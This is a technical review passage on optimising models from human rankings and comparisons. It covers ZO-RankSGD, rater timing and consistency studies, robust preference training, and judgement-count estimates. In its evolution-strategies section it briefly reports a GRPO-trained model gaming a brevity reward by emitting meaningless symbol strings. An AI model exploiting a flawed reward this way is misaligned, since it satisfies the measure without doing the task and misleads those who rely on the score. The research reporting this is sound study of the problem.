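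| Query | Points evaluated | Edges | N/\|E\|² | Typical angle to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison (2,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 85° |
| Rank all of ten (10,10) | 10 | 45 | 0.36 | 74° |
| Best of a hundred (100,1) | 100 | 99 | 0.99 | 76° |

The complete ranking of ten still does slightly better, with a tenth as many points. Tang and colleagues also found that (10,10) did better than (100,1) when they ran the algorithm on two functions of 100 parameters, using μ = 0.01 and a line search.

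### Tests in which a program supplied the rankings

The two functions were the squared length of x and the Rosenbrock function,

f(x) = the sum over i = 1, …, 99 of (1 − xᵢ)² + 100(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ²)².

Tang and colleagues compared ZO-RankSGD with four other methods. ZO-SGD uses the values of f. SCOBO, from Cai and colleagues' work on one-bit gradient estimates, uses separate pairwise comparisons. GLD-Fast uses only which point is best. CMA-ES, an older and widely used method, also uses ranks, and gradually adapts the shape of the distribution from which it samples new points. Each method could evaluate 15 points per round, and the methods that estimate a gradient used five of these for the line search. Tang and colleagues tuned the settings of every method and averaged the results over ten runs.

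ZO-RankSGD did better than SCOBO, GLD-Fast and CMA-ES on both functions, and about as well as ZO-SGD. The match with ZO-SGD suggests that hiding the values reduces performance very little when the rankings are complete and correct. The pattern was similar with 10,000 parameters, although that test left out CMA-ES, which would have had to update a table of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers.

The robot experiments used Reacher, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, three standard tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator. The policies were linear, so each action was a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings, and they had only 24, 18 and 108 parameters respectively. In each query the algorithm tried five policies, and a (5,5)-ranking oracle sorted the attempts by their true total reward. The algorithm used equal, steadily shrinking values of η and μ, with no line search. ZO-RankSGD clearly outperformed CMA-ES on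 all three tasks and again roughly matched ZO-SGD, which received the actual rewards.

A further experiment compared ZO-RankSGD with SCOBO to measure how useful a ranking is relative to separate pairwise comparisons. Ranking five attempts gives ten pairwise comparisons, but these overlap. SCOBO gets four independent comparisons from five attempts and ten from eleven. As Tang and colleagues predicted, ZO-RankSGD with five ranked attempts performed better than SCOBO with four independent comparisons and worse than SCOBO with ten.

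In a preliminary test of mistaken rankings, Tang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the function's values before sorting them. ZO-RankSGD performed about as well as ZO-SGD at each noise level, and better on the Rosenbrock function. This noise mostly swaps points with similar values and isn't biased in any direction. The test doesn't cover a rater who consistently prefers the wrong feature, gives up on a long list, or changes standards between rounds.

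How well ZO-RankSGD compares with its rivals depends on which resource is limited. *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?* (Pan, Xia and Chan, 2026) used it as a baseline on two small regression problems, predicting aerofoil noise (six parameters) and concrete strength (nine). The paper's own method tests points in opposite pairs, x + v and x − v, and looks for a gradient direction consistent with the resulting order. Suppose a step along v is worse than a step along w, but a step along −v is better than one along −w. The slope along v must then be greater than the slope along w, whatever the curvature, provided it is the same in opposite directions, as it is in these problems.

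Pan and colleagues gave both methods 16 rounds and the same number of evaluations, 489 for the aerofoil and 681 for the concrete. Their method finished 37% as far above the minimum as ZO-RankSGD on the aerofoil problem and 65% as far on the concrete problem. So averaging the differences, as ZO-RankSGD does, fails to use some of the information in the ranking.

CMA-ES ended this test with a gap about five times as large as ZO-RankSGD's on the aerofoil problem and three times as large on the concrete problem. But when Pan and colleagues lifted the limit on rounds and kept almost the same number of evaluations, CMA-ES used 54 and 68 rounds on the two problems and reached gaps less than a thirtieth the size of ZO-RankSGD's. The advantage over CMA-ES that Tang and colleagues found for ZO-RankSGD therefore does not hold in general. It is more plausible where each round means waiting for a person,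 or where there are too many parameters for CMA-ES to handle.

In all of these tests, a program computed the ranking from values it already had. The tests support the claim that an optimiser can work from rankings alone, on functions with up to 10,000 parameters and policies with up to 108, but they provide no evidence about what people's rankings contain.

### Steering pictures with human rankings

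The only experiment with human judgements concerns Stable Diffusion, whose users commonly try several samples of random noise and keep the best picture. Tang and colleagues instead used ZO-RankSGD to search for better noise, treating the noise as x. They chose a sampling method that adds no further randomness, so the same noise always gives the same picture. They also showed, using a skiing teddy bear as the example, that small changes to the noise usually give similar pictures, which is necessary for estimating a slope from a ranking of nearby points.

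The interface showed six pictures per round. In a ranking round, the user chose how many of the best pictures to rank and put them in order. In a line-search round, the user only picked the best picture. Tang and colleagues set μ to 0.1, which they judged small enough for the method and large enough for people to notice the differences. They ran 10 to 20 rounds for each final picture, which meant showing the user 60 to 120 images, and took their prompts from an online list of popular prompts.

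This version of the algorithm differs from the one in the theorem. It saves the best picture from each ranking round and includes it in the next line search. If the current picture is ranked best in the line search, the algorithm draws new perturbations around it and averages the new gradient estimate with the earlier ones. Tang and colleagues describe the result as a combination of ZO-RankSGD and direct search, which moves to the best point tried so far.

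That addition makes it hard to tell what produced the improvements. Tang and colleagues give the noise as 576 numbers, although Stable Diffusion's usual noise is larger. With 576 parameters, the calculation used for the table shows that a complete ranking of six pictures gives an estimate typically about 85° from the true gradient. A few such steps may help, but keeping the best of a hundred pictures would help too. A fair test would give users the same number of pictures made from new random noise and let them keep their favourite. The paper doesn't include this test, though it does show starting pictures that were the best of several random samples, but not of 60 to 120.

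To compare human rankings with a program's, Tang and colleagues also ran the algorithm for 50 rounds with rankings from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Some of the resulting pictures looked worse than the originals. This is a useful warning about replacing a person with an automatic score, but it rests on the researchers' own reading of selected examples. They had also ranked the pictures in the human condition, so they were judging results shaped by their own taste. Neither comparison used independent raters, a count of wins, or prompts chosen in advance.

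Tang and colleagues say that the method is designed to adapt a model's output to a new user's needs while it is in use, not to fine-tune the model. A user who spends 15 rounds correcting the fingers in one picture gets a better picture, but the model is unchanged and still tends to draw fingers badly on the next prompt.

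## Asking people to rank: how many items, how different, how consistent

Researchers have asked people to rank six pictures at a time, to rank up to nine responses, or to pick only the best of four. Longer lists provide more information but take longer to rank. More similar options suit an optimiser but are harder for people to tell apart. How useful the answers are also depends on whether the rater has a settled preference.

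### How many items to show

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of asking people about the emotional tone of words, to train a classifier that separates positive words, such as "healthy", from negative ones, such as "scary". People could label one word, pick the most positive (or most negative) word in a set and label it, or rank the whole set and mark where the positive words end.

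The researchers timed people recruited through Prolific, an online research panel. After removing those who failed attention checks, they had data from 83 people for picking and 63 for ranking. Response times rose roughly in a straight line with the number of words, n:

- picking: 4.01 + 0.63n seconds
- ranking: −0.32 + 4.41n seconds

Each extra word adds about 0.6 seconds to a pick and more than 4 seconds to a ranking. The paper gives 4.37 seconds for a single label, which looks like an extrapolation because it equals the average of the two lines at n = 1.

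The number of questions needed comes from a separate simulation, in which a program answered in place of a human annotator. The program drew each word's score at random, using the average and spread from an existing crowdsourced dataset, and based its answers on those scores. The table combines the two sources for sets of four words that the learning algorithm chose.

| Question | Time per question | Most information per answer | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
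|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 s | 1 bit | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick one of four and label it | 6.5 s | 3 bits | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four and mark the dividing line | 17.3 s | 6.9 bits | 191 | 55 min |

Ranking needed the fewest questions, but picking took the least time. The total times are real response times multiplied by simulated question counts, so the 51 minutes to train a classifier is an estimate, not a measured time.

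Most of the pattern follows from the information column. Four words can be ordered in 24 ways and the dividing line can go in five places, which makes 120 possible answers, or log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits. (The paper prints 4.3 bits, but its formula gives 6.9.) Multiplying the bits per answer by the number of questions gives between 1,300 and 1,410 bits for all three methods. The total time therefore depended on how fast people could supply those bits. They supplied at most 0.23 bits a second with labels, 0.46 with picks and 0.40 with rankings.

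By the same arithmetic, ranking ten words supplies up to 25 bits in 44 seconds, or 0.58 bits a second. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also estimated that ten-word rankings give the most information per second, and that ranking gives more than picking at every set size, even with four words. Picking did best with three words. When they changed the assumed response times, however, picking between two words became the best question overall.

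The four-minute gap between picking and ranking is also too small to assume it holds for other material. Both questions require the rater to read all four items. If each item took a quarter of a second longer to read, the totals would be equal, and beyond that ranking would take less time. A chatbot's response can take a minute to read, so the extra seconds spent on ordering look small by comparison. But people who rank long responses may have to reread them, and a test on single words doesn't measure how long that takes. A team therefore needs to time its own raters on its own material.

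How much a team loses by asking only for the winner depends on what it wants to learn. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, study how to recover the whole order of a fixed set of items. In their model, each item has a hidden utility, and the person adds fresh random noise to every utility before answering each question. The noise can follow any log-concave distribution, a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the normal curve and the noise behind the Plackett–Luce model. The recovered order may swap two items only if their utilities differ by less than ε.

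If V is an upper limit on the variance of the noise, the number of questions needed grows as

- V/ε² when each answer is a full ranking
- V/(P_min ε²) when each answer names only the winner

where P_min is the probability that the least-favoured item wins. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the worst one wins about 9% of the time under the Plackett–Luce model, so winner-only questions need roughly 11 times as many answers. With four responses and rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the worst wins only 3% of the time and the factor is about 31. Winner-only questions need so many more answers because they give information about the relative order of two poor responses only when one of them wins.

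For four items, P_min can't exceed a quarter, so the factor is at least 4. Ranking four words took only 2.7 times as long as picking one, which suggests that ranking is the quicker way to recover a full order. This assumes, as the model does, that people order the bottom of a list as carefully as they choose the top. Picking may be better for a team that only wants the best response. Alovisetti and colleagues leave open the cases between picking one item and ranking them all, such as ranking the best three of ten.

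### How different the items should be

People are least reliable on the close comparisons that an optimiser needs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks the better of two responses 60% of the time when their rewards differ by 0.4, 55% when they differ by 0.2 and 51% when they differ by 0.04. For a majority vote to be right 95% of the time, a team would need about 65, 270 and 6,800 independent votes respectively. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the votes needed, so making the perturbations ten times smaller means collecting about a hundred times as many votes for each reliable comparison.

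El Bakkali, Bouftini and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, show what this does to a convergence guarantee. Their algorithm takes a random step, asks whether the new point is better, and moves there only if the answer is yes. Suppose first that the rater is right with probability at least 1/2 + p on every pair, however close. Reaching an average gradient length of ε then takes on the order of

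k/(p²ε²) comparisons,

where k is the number of independent directions in which the objective actually changes.

They then assume that the rater becomes less reliable as the two options approach a tie. The algorithm now has to repeat each comparison many times and add up the answers, which raises the total number of comparisons to the order of k²/ε⁴. Halving ε therefore multiplies the total by 16 instead of 4. The extra factor, k/ε², is the number of repeats per pair. The repeats are needed because the slope is gentle near a stationary point and the steps must be short, so the old and new points have almost the same value.

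Even this guarantee requires raters to answer with a number from −1 to 1 rather than just choose A or B. The sign gives the preferred option, and the size gives the rater's confidence. El Bakkali and colleagues assume that confidence falls near a tie, so someone who can't see a difference answers close to 0 and adds little noise to the sum. A plain choice counts as 1 or −1 however unsure the person is. Repeating their calculation with plain choices gives a total of order k³/ε⁶ comparisons, so halving ε multiplies the total by 64.

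We don't yet know whether people's stated confidence falls as it should, because the comparisons in the paper's experiments came from a language model's training loss or from simulated experts. A team could settle this for its own project with a pilot study. It would show raters pairs made with several sizes of perturbation, repeat some of the pairs, and then use the smallest size at which most answers stay the same.

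The options don't have to be close in quality to train a reward model, but comparing very unequal ones is a poor use of raters' time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information one comparison gives about the size of a reward gap is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of choosing the better option. This product is 0.25 when the rewards are equal, 0.20 when they differ by 1 and only 0.02 when they differ by 4, because the rater is then almost certain to choose the better option.

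Near-ties aren't always the best choice either. A question is worth asking if the answer is uncertain because the model has not yet learned what people think, but not if people themselves waver. To separate the two cases, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues sample several classifiers that all fit the answers so far. Their algorithm then selects words on which these classifiers make confident but conflicting predictions. It avoids neutral words such as "table", which people label unpredictably.

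Without this selection, reaching 75% accuracy with random sets of four words took 315 rankings instead of 191, or about 700 picks instead of 468. That is about 91 minutes of ranking or 76 minutes of picking, so choosing the words well saved more time than switching between ranking and picking.

### How consistent one rater is

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who contradicted themselves in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people used a similar scale to rate how harmful prompts were.

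The researchers measured how similar prompts were using a language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. They paired prompts rated by the same person if the similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

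By this test, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%) were inconsistent. The median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, and the median PluriHarms annotator on 37%.

These rates overstate how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers matched the PRISM pairs by prompt, and two different replies to the same prompt can deserve different scores. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. The figure of 56% seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, also matched by prompt, of which 55% were inconsistent.

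PluriHarms has a similar problem. Of its 673 observations, 392 concern pairs of prompts that the researchers considered unequal in harm. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school holds about its pupils. The clearest evidence comes from the three pairs they judged equivalent, where 17% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

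Both datasets also contain scores, which may be less consistent than rankings. Someone who scores everything 20 points higher on Tuesday than on Monday is inconsistent by this test but would produce the same ranking on both days.

Some of the conflicts are still hard to explain away. In 44 PRISM cases the same person had scored the same reply by the same model to the same prompt, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so they illustrate the kinds of conflict but not how common they are. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by likely cause:

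- In 25 cases they saw no real preference to measure. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- In 14 they thought the person had built a judgement on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.
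- Four looked like mistakes. A chatbot had merely repeated the user's words, and one person gave this a 1 on one occasion and a 47 on another.
- One seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view.

The researchers sorted the cases by their own judgment. They placed a case in the largest group mainly when they couldn't imagine anyone having a stable preference about such content, so it isn't surprising that every conflict over a greeting ended up there. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether someone had no preference or wasn't paying attention.

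A defender of RLHF can accept that people answer inconsistently and still trust the data, because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require them to give the same answer every time. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of cases, that share measures a weak preference, and a reward model can include extra parameters for less reliable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this view is often right when people are weighing legitimate considerations differently. They object that it doesn't distinguish those cases from ones where people have no preference or respond to something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question.

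The reply is convincing for random variation. Suppose that 30% of a rater's answers are coin tosses and the rest favour A 80% of the time. A then wins 71% of the comparisons, and the inferred reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90, but the order stays correct. Collecting more answers helps with this kind of noise, but if raters tend to choose whichever response appears first or runs longer, extra data makes a wrong conclusion look more certain.

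Ghafouri and colleagues do report one sign of a systematic effect. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, though, they measured consistency by how much a person's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme, relative to a personal baseline, so some of the people they removed may have drawn finer distinctions between prompts. They also leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model, so it is safer to find the cause of the variation before discarding anyone's answers.

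### Checks to run before training

Showing a rater some pairs twice helps to reveal the kind of noise in a dataset and gives an estimate of the error rate. The repeats should come days apart if possible, so that raters don't remember their answers. If a rater errs independently with probability e each time, two answers to the same question agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 82% corresponds to an error rate of 10%, and agreement near 50% means that the answers carry almost no information.

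Some of the repeats should swap the positions of the two responses. Random slips favour the left and right positions about equally, so if most of a rater's changed answers come from choosing the left-hand response both times, the layout is influencing the choice. Randomising positions throughout the study stops this bias from favouring any particular response, although the affected answers still add noise.

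A third check is for cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A ranking can't contain a cycle because it puts the items in a single order, so the team has to present some sets of three as separate pairs. Someone choosing at random will produce a cycle in 25% of these sets. Someone with a definite order and an error rate of e on every pair will produce one with probability e(1 − e), which is 9% when e is 10%. If cycles are much more common than the repeats would lead the team to expect, that suggests the person is judging different pairs by different standards, such as accuracy in one and tone in another.

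Raters should also be able to call two responses equal. Ghafouri and colleagues note from survey research that the pattern of answers shifts dramatically when people may say "I don't know". Raters who are forced to choose between responses they find equal will pick at random, and the data will record that pick as a preference. An algorithm like El Bakkali and colleagues' can count a tie as 0, which roughly approximates the fading confidence that their proof requires. Many ties are also a sign that the perturbations are too small for raters to see.

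These checks will not catch a rater who consistently misunderstands the question. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the team meant "easy to act on", can pass them all. To find such cases, the team has to ask raters to explain some of their choices.

### What robust training can repair

Since some bias will get past any set of checks, a team may want a training method that tolerates it. In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) assume that each observed preference probability lies within a distance ρ of the ideal one. With ρ = 0.075, if the observed preference is 70%, the ideal one could be anywhere from 62.5% to 77.5%. Their method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable probabilities in that range. It also collects comparisons between the current policy's own responses, so the data stay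 up to date.

The worst case turns out to have a simple formula. For two responses A and B, let h be the change in the logarithm of A's probability since the start of training, minus the same change for B. If A has become twice as probable and B half as probable, h is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. Moving the preference probability by ρ in the worst direction adds ρβ|h| to the loss, where β is the constant from the KL penalty. Averaged over the policy's responses, this gives

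robust loss = ordinary loss + ρβ × average |h|.

The added term pulls the policy back towards the starting model. For a single pair in isolation, it prevents any change unless the observed preference is more than ρ away from 50%. With ρ = 0.075, preferences between 42.5% and 57.5% have no effect on the policy, and the others have a weaker effect. This protects against a modest bias that makes one of two equally good responses look better.

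Li and colleagues tested the method on a small artificial problem with 12 candidate responses per prompt. Wherever style conflicted with true quality, they distorted the preferences by up to 0.075 in favour of responses with a particular style. Robust training reduced the average |h| from 0.4928 to 0.0025 and the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932. But it withstood the bias by learning almost nothing. The loss measured against the ideal preferences rose from 0.6923 to 0.6931, which is log 2 to four decimal places, the loss of a policy that has not changed.

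Nobody knows the right value of ρ in practice, and Li and colleagues treat it as a setting to choose by validation. Swapping the positions of responses can show how large a layout bias is, but a bias that all the raters share, such as a taste for long answers, can be detected only by comparing their choices with judgements the team has other reasons to trust. The method cannot distinguish biased preferences from genuine ones. If raters choose the longer of two equally good responses 65% of the time, setting ρ to 0.075 leaves part of that bias in place. Setting it to 0.15 removes the bias but also every genuine preference of the same strength or weaker.

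## How many human judgements direct optimisation needs

A team that optimises a model directly against live rankings pays for every question the algorithm asks. The total is a product of three numbers:

human judgements = rounds × questions per round × people who answer each question.

The number of rounds depends mainly on how many parameters the algorithm adjusts. The other two numbers depend on noise, because comparing two whole policies means averaging over prompts and raters.

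### Why the count grows with the number of parameters

Jamieson and colleagues proved a lower bound, a number of comparisons that any algorithm needs on at least some functions. For n parameters and an error of ε in the objective's value, that number grows as

- n × log(1/ε) if the rater is equally reliable however close the options are
- n/ε² if the rater's advantage over a coin toss shrinks in proportion to the gap, as it does for close options under the Bradley–Terry model.

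The proof uses a family of at least 2^(n/8) bowl-shaped functions, each with its lowest point at a different corner of an n-dimensional cube. An algorithm that gets close enough to the lowest point has in effect identified the corner. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so even with a rater who never makes mistakes, finding the corner takes at least n/8 comparisons, which is a billion for a model with 8 billion parameters.

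Longer rankings reduce the number of judgements needed, but only by a fixed factor. Ten items can appear in 10! orders, so a complete ranking of ten supplies at most 21.8 bits, and replacing the billion comparisons would take at least 46 million rankings. People need 44 seconds to rank ten single words, and at that speed the rankings would take about 280 working years of 2,000 hours each.

Asking for scores instead of rankings would not remove the dependence on n. Jamieson and colleagues found that the error falls no faster than 1/√T after T queries, whether the algorithm sees noisy values or noisy comparisons. With noisy gradients it can fall as 1/T, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 10 times as many queries instead of 100 times.

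A lower bound can also understate how many comparisons are needed. Jamieson and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of n³/ε² comparisons in the Bradley–Terry case, far more than their own lower bound. For a broader class of convex functions, *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a lower bound for deterministic algorithms that grows almost with the square of the number of parameters, even when the algorithm receives exact function values. Exact comparisons can't do better on those functions, because an algorithm can compute them from the values.

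### A deliberately crude estimate

We can use ZO-RankSGD's convergence guarantee to quickly estimate how many rounds of ranking a particular model would need. The guaranteed gradient length after T rounds shrinks as √(d/T), where d is the number of parameters. If we ignore the constants, setting √(d/T) to 0.1 gives T = 100d. The table assumes one ranking per round and 17 seconds per ranking, the time people took to order four words.

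| What the algorithm adjusts | Parameters | Rankings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three generation settings | 3 | 300 | 1.4 hours |
| The noise behind one picture | 576 | 57,600 | 272 hours |
| The largest test function for ZO-RankSGD | 10,000 | 1 million | 2.4 working years |
| A language model | 8 billion | 800 billion | 1.9 million working years |

The last figure is equivalent to one person ranking without a break for about 430,000 years. It comes from a worst-case bound, which gives enough rounds for even the most difficult smooth function, so it is not a forecast. The constants we dropped could also make it much larger or smaller. Human taste has no natural units, so a gradient length of 0.1 has no fixed meaning for it.

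Tang and colleagues stopped the picture experiment after 10 to 20 rounds, although the estimate would have been 57,600. They wanted a better picture and didn't need to reach a stationary point. A team fine-tuning a language model usually doesn't need to reach one either.

The estimate is also too low because it counts only one ranking per round, when reliably ordering two similar policies can take thousands of comparisons.

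### When only a few directions matter

The strongest reason to expect to need fewer judgements is that most changes to a large model's weights may make no difference to the task. The number of independent directions that do matter is the intrinsic dimension, k. The random search of El Bakkali and colleagues benefits from a small k even when k is unknown. Each random step has a part along the directions that matter and a part that doesn't affect which point is better, so the algorithm behaves as if it were searching in k dimensions.

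El Bakkali and colleagues list values of k for six combinations of a language model and a task. Each task is to judge whether two sentences, or two questions, mean the same thing. The models have between 110 million and 355 million parameters, but k ranges only from 207 to 1,608. On the same task, k was 1,608 for BERT-Base and 207 for RoBERTa-Large, which has three times as many parameters. The number of rounds the search needed to match ordinary gradient training fell roughly in line with k.

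Replacing 355 million with k = 207 reduces the crude estimate from 35.5 billion comparisons to 20,700. The actual reduction depends on the raters. The table uses the paper's rates and the extension to plain choices, with ε = 0.1, and again ignores constants. It keeps the 17 seconds per answer so that the times are comparable, although a single pair can take less.

| Rater | Growth | Comparisons | Time |
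|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | k/ε² | 20,700 | 98 hours |
| Right 75% of the time, however close the options | 4k/ε² | 82,800 | 391 hours |
| Less reliable near ties, reports confidence | k²/ε⁴ | 428 million | 1,000 working years |
| Less reliable near ties, only picks one | k³/ε⁶ | 8.9 trillion | 21 million working years |

The estimate in the last row is higher than the one for 8 billion parameters and perfect rankings. These figures are guarantees for one algorithm, so a better one might need far fewer answers. But a low intrinsic dimension alone doesn't determine how many answers are needed, because raters' reliability on close pairs matters at least as much.

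The theorem also requires the slope to lie within the same k directions everywhere. If m other directions have a slight effect, of size at most τ, the bound gains a term proportional to τ√m/p that more comparisons don't reduce. Here p is the rater's advantage over a coin toss.

It is also uncertain whether k stays in the hundreds for a general assistant. Deciding whether two sentences match is a narrow task with a known answer, while people want an assistant to be accurate, polite, brief and much else across every kind of request. El Bakkali and colleagues also tested the search on six simulated-robot tasks, with 600 rounds of 64 attempts each, and found it competitive with RLHF and DPO. Neither set of experiments used human comparisons.

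### Evolution strategies with a population of 30

Evolution strategies provide more direct evidence that billions of parameters are manageable. They try random variations of a set of parameters and move towards the ones that do well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to every parameter of language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

In each round, Qiu and colleagues made 30 versions of the model by adding small random noise to all its weights, and scored each version on the task. They averaged the 30 noise vectors, weighting each by how far its version's score was above or below the round's mean, and moved the model a small step in that direction. ZO-RankSGD does nearly the same, but weights each noise vector according to its version's place in a ranking. A common refinement of evolution strategies also converts scores to ranks, but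 Qiu and colleagues left it out for simplicity.

Earlier projects had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with a few million parameters at most. Qiu and colleagues suggest that low intrinsic dimension may explain why a population of 30 was enough. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports that later work by Liang and colleagues supports this explanation, finding that only a few directions account for most of the curvature of the fine-tuning objective.

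Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models, accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points with evolution strategies, 17.9 with PPO and 21.4 with the better version of GRPO. One model with 3 billion parameters rose from 10.0% to 60.5% with evolution strategies and to 32.5% with GRPO.

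A second test trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give shorter answers, using only two training questions. With GRPO, the model sometimes earned a high reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the KL penalty was strong enough. With evolution strategies, it did not do this even without a penalty. This is some evidence that evolution strategies are less prone to exploiting a flawed reward, but the evaluation used only eight simple questions, such as what the capital of France is.

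Follow-up studies in 2026 confirm that the method works but differ on its advantages. Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same code and came within three or four points of GRPO on two models. GRPO stayed ahead on Countdown, which conflicts with the original result. They suggest that differences in GRPO's implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the conflict. They also found that small models lost more of their earlier abilities with evolution strategies than with GRPO. Hoy and colleagues report that Abdi's team attributed this to larger changes spread over more of the weights.

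*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) found less forgetting with evolution strategies than with reinforcement learning in larger models. The team, which overlaps with the original one, trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems. After training with evolution strategies, one 7-billion-parameter model failed 24 problems across three test sets that it could solve before, compared with 106 after reinforcement learning. Those problems were close to the training material, so the count doesn't measure damage to unrelated abilities. On a set of school mathematics problems, evolution strategies usually caught up with reinforcement learning when the model had two attempts at each problem, and did better with more.

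None of this work asked people for judgements. A program checked whether each Countdown equation was correct and in the right format, and the reward for brevity was the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. The models always chose the most probable next word, so any difference in score came from the weights and not from sampling luck. Converting the scores to ranks would be easy, but replacing the program with people would be hard.

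The settings of the Countdown run show what that would cost. If each of the 30 versions answers all 200 training questions in each of 500 rounds, people have to judge

30 × 500 × 200 = 3 million answers.

At one minute per answer, that is 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work for one person. Meta's raters read about 2.8 million responses for the Llama 2 comparisons, so a large company could collect this many judgements. But they would cover only a single run on one narrow task, and a run with different settings would produce new versions and need new answers. The rounds also have to happen in sequence, because each depends on the one before. If raters took a day to give the 6,000 answers in each round, the run would last 500 days.

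The brevity run used 30 versions, 1,000 rounds and two questions, or 60,000 answers in total. At 4.4 seconds per answer, the rate at which people rank single words, judging them would take about 73 hours. This assumes that people could order lists of 30 that quickly and see the small differences in length that the program measured exactly. Live ranking may therefore be practical even with billions of parameters, for a goal that a few short examples can express.

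### Estimating the size of a preference from votes

Raters can judge only what a policy produces. Zhang and Ying (2024) built this limit into their method in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*.

Their algorithm, ZPG, works with trajectories, which are complete records of what a policy did in one attempt. Each round has five steps.

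1. Draw a random direction v and create a second policy by moving the parameters a distance μ along it.
2. Run both policies N times and pair up their trajectories.
3. Show each pair to M people and record the share p who prefer the second policy's trajectory.
4. Convert each share into a difference in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference is log(p/(1 − p)).
5. Average the N differences to estimate how much better the second policy is, and move the parameters along v in proportion, or the opposite way if the average is negative.

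Step 4 makes this more than a ranking method because it estimates the size of the reward gap from the share of people who prefer each trajectory. If 73 people in 100 prefer one trajectory to another, the formula gives a gap of about 1. If 99 prefer it, the gap is 4.6. Each person only picks a winner, and a single correct ranking would give only the order of the two trajectories.

The conversion works only if people disagree, or make mistakes, at the rate the formula predicts. If everyone always chose the better trajectory, p would be 0 or 1 for every pair and the formula would return an infinite gap. Zhang and Ying therefore limit p to a range, from 0.001 to 0.999 in their experiments. With perfect raters, the formula would then return 6.9 for every gap, whatever its true size. If raters are more consistent than the Bradley–Terry model assumes, ZPG overestimates the gaps.

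Small panels also bias the estimated difference, because the conversion isn't a straight line and random errors in p therefore don't cancel out. Zhang and Ying call this bias the main difficulty in their analysis. A smaller μ magnifies it, because the algorithm divides the estimated difference by μ to get a slope. In their theorem, μ must be at least of the order of 1/M^(1/4), so halving μ, the distance between the policies, takes a panel 16 times as large.

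The theorem bounds the average squared gradient length by a sum of three terms, where H is the number of steps in a trajectory and T the number of rounds:

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N.

They represent the limited number of rounds, the limited panel and the limited number of trajectories. Making all three as small as ε takes a total of

T × M × N = O((d⁸H³/ε⁵) × log(d/ε)) human answers.

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the main factor by 256. As with ZO-RankSGD, the policy is guaranteed only to approach a stationary point.

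Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a grid of 25 squares, some with a random reward or penalty. A simulated agent takes 20 steps, and each step goes the opposite way with probability 0.4. The policy has 100 parameters, one for each of the four moves from each square. The algorithm ran for 1,000 rounds with 1,000 pairs per round and 1,000 simulated panellists per pair, for a total of a billion answers. At four seconds per answer, a typical time for comparing short video clips in Christiano and colleagues' study, one person would need about 560 working years to give that many.

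For 100 parameters, 20 steps and a gradient length of 0.1 (so ε = 0.01), the theorem's formula, d⁸H³/ε⁵, gives 8 × 10²⁹. The experiment produced a good policy with a tiny fraction of that number, which is another reason to use such formulas to judge how the number of judgements grows rather than to predict how many a task will need.

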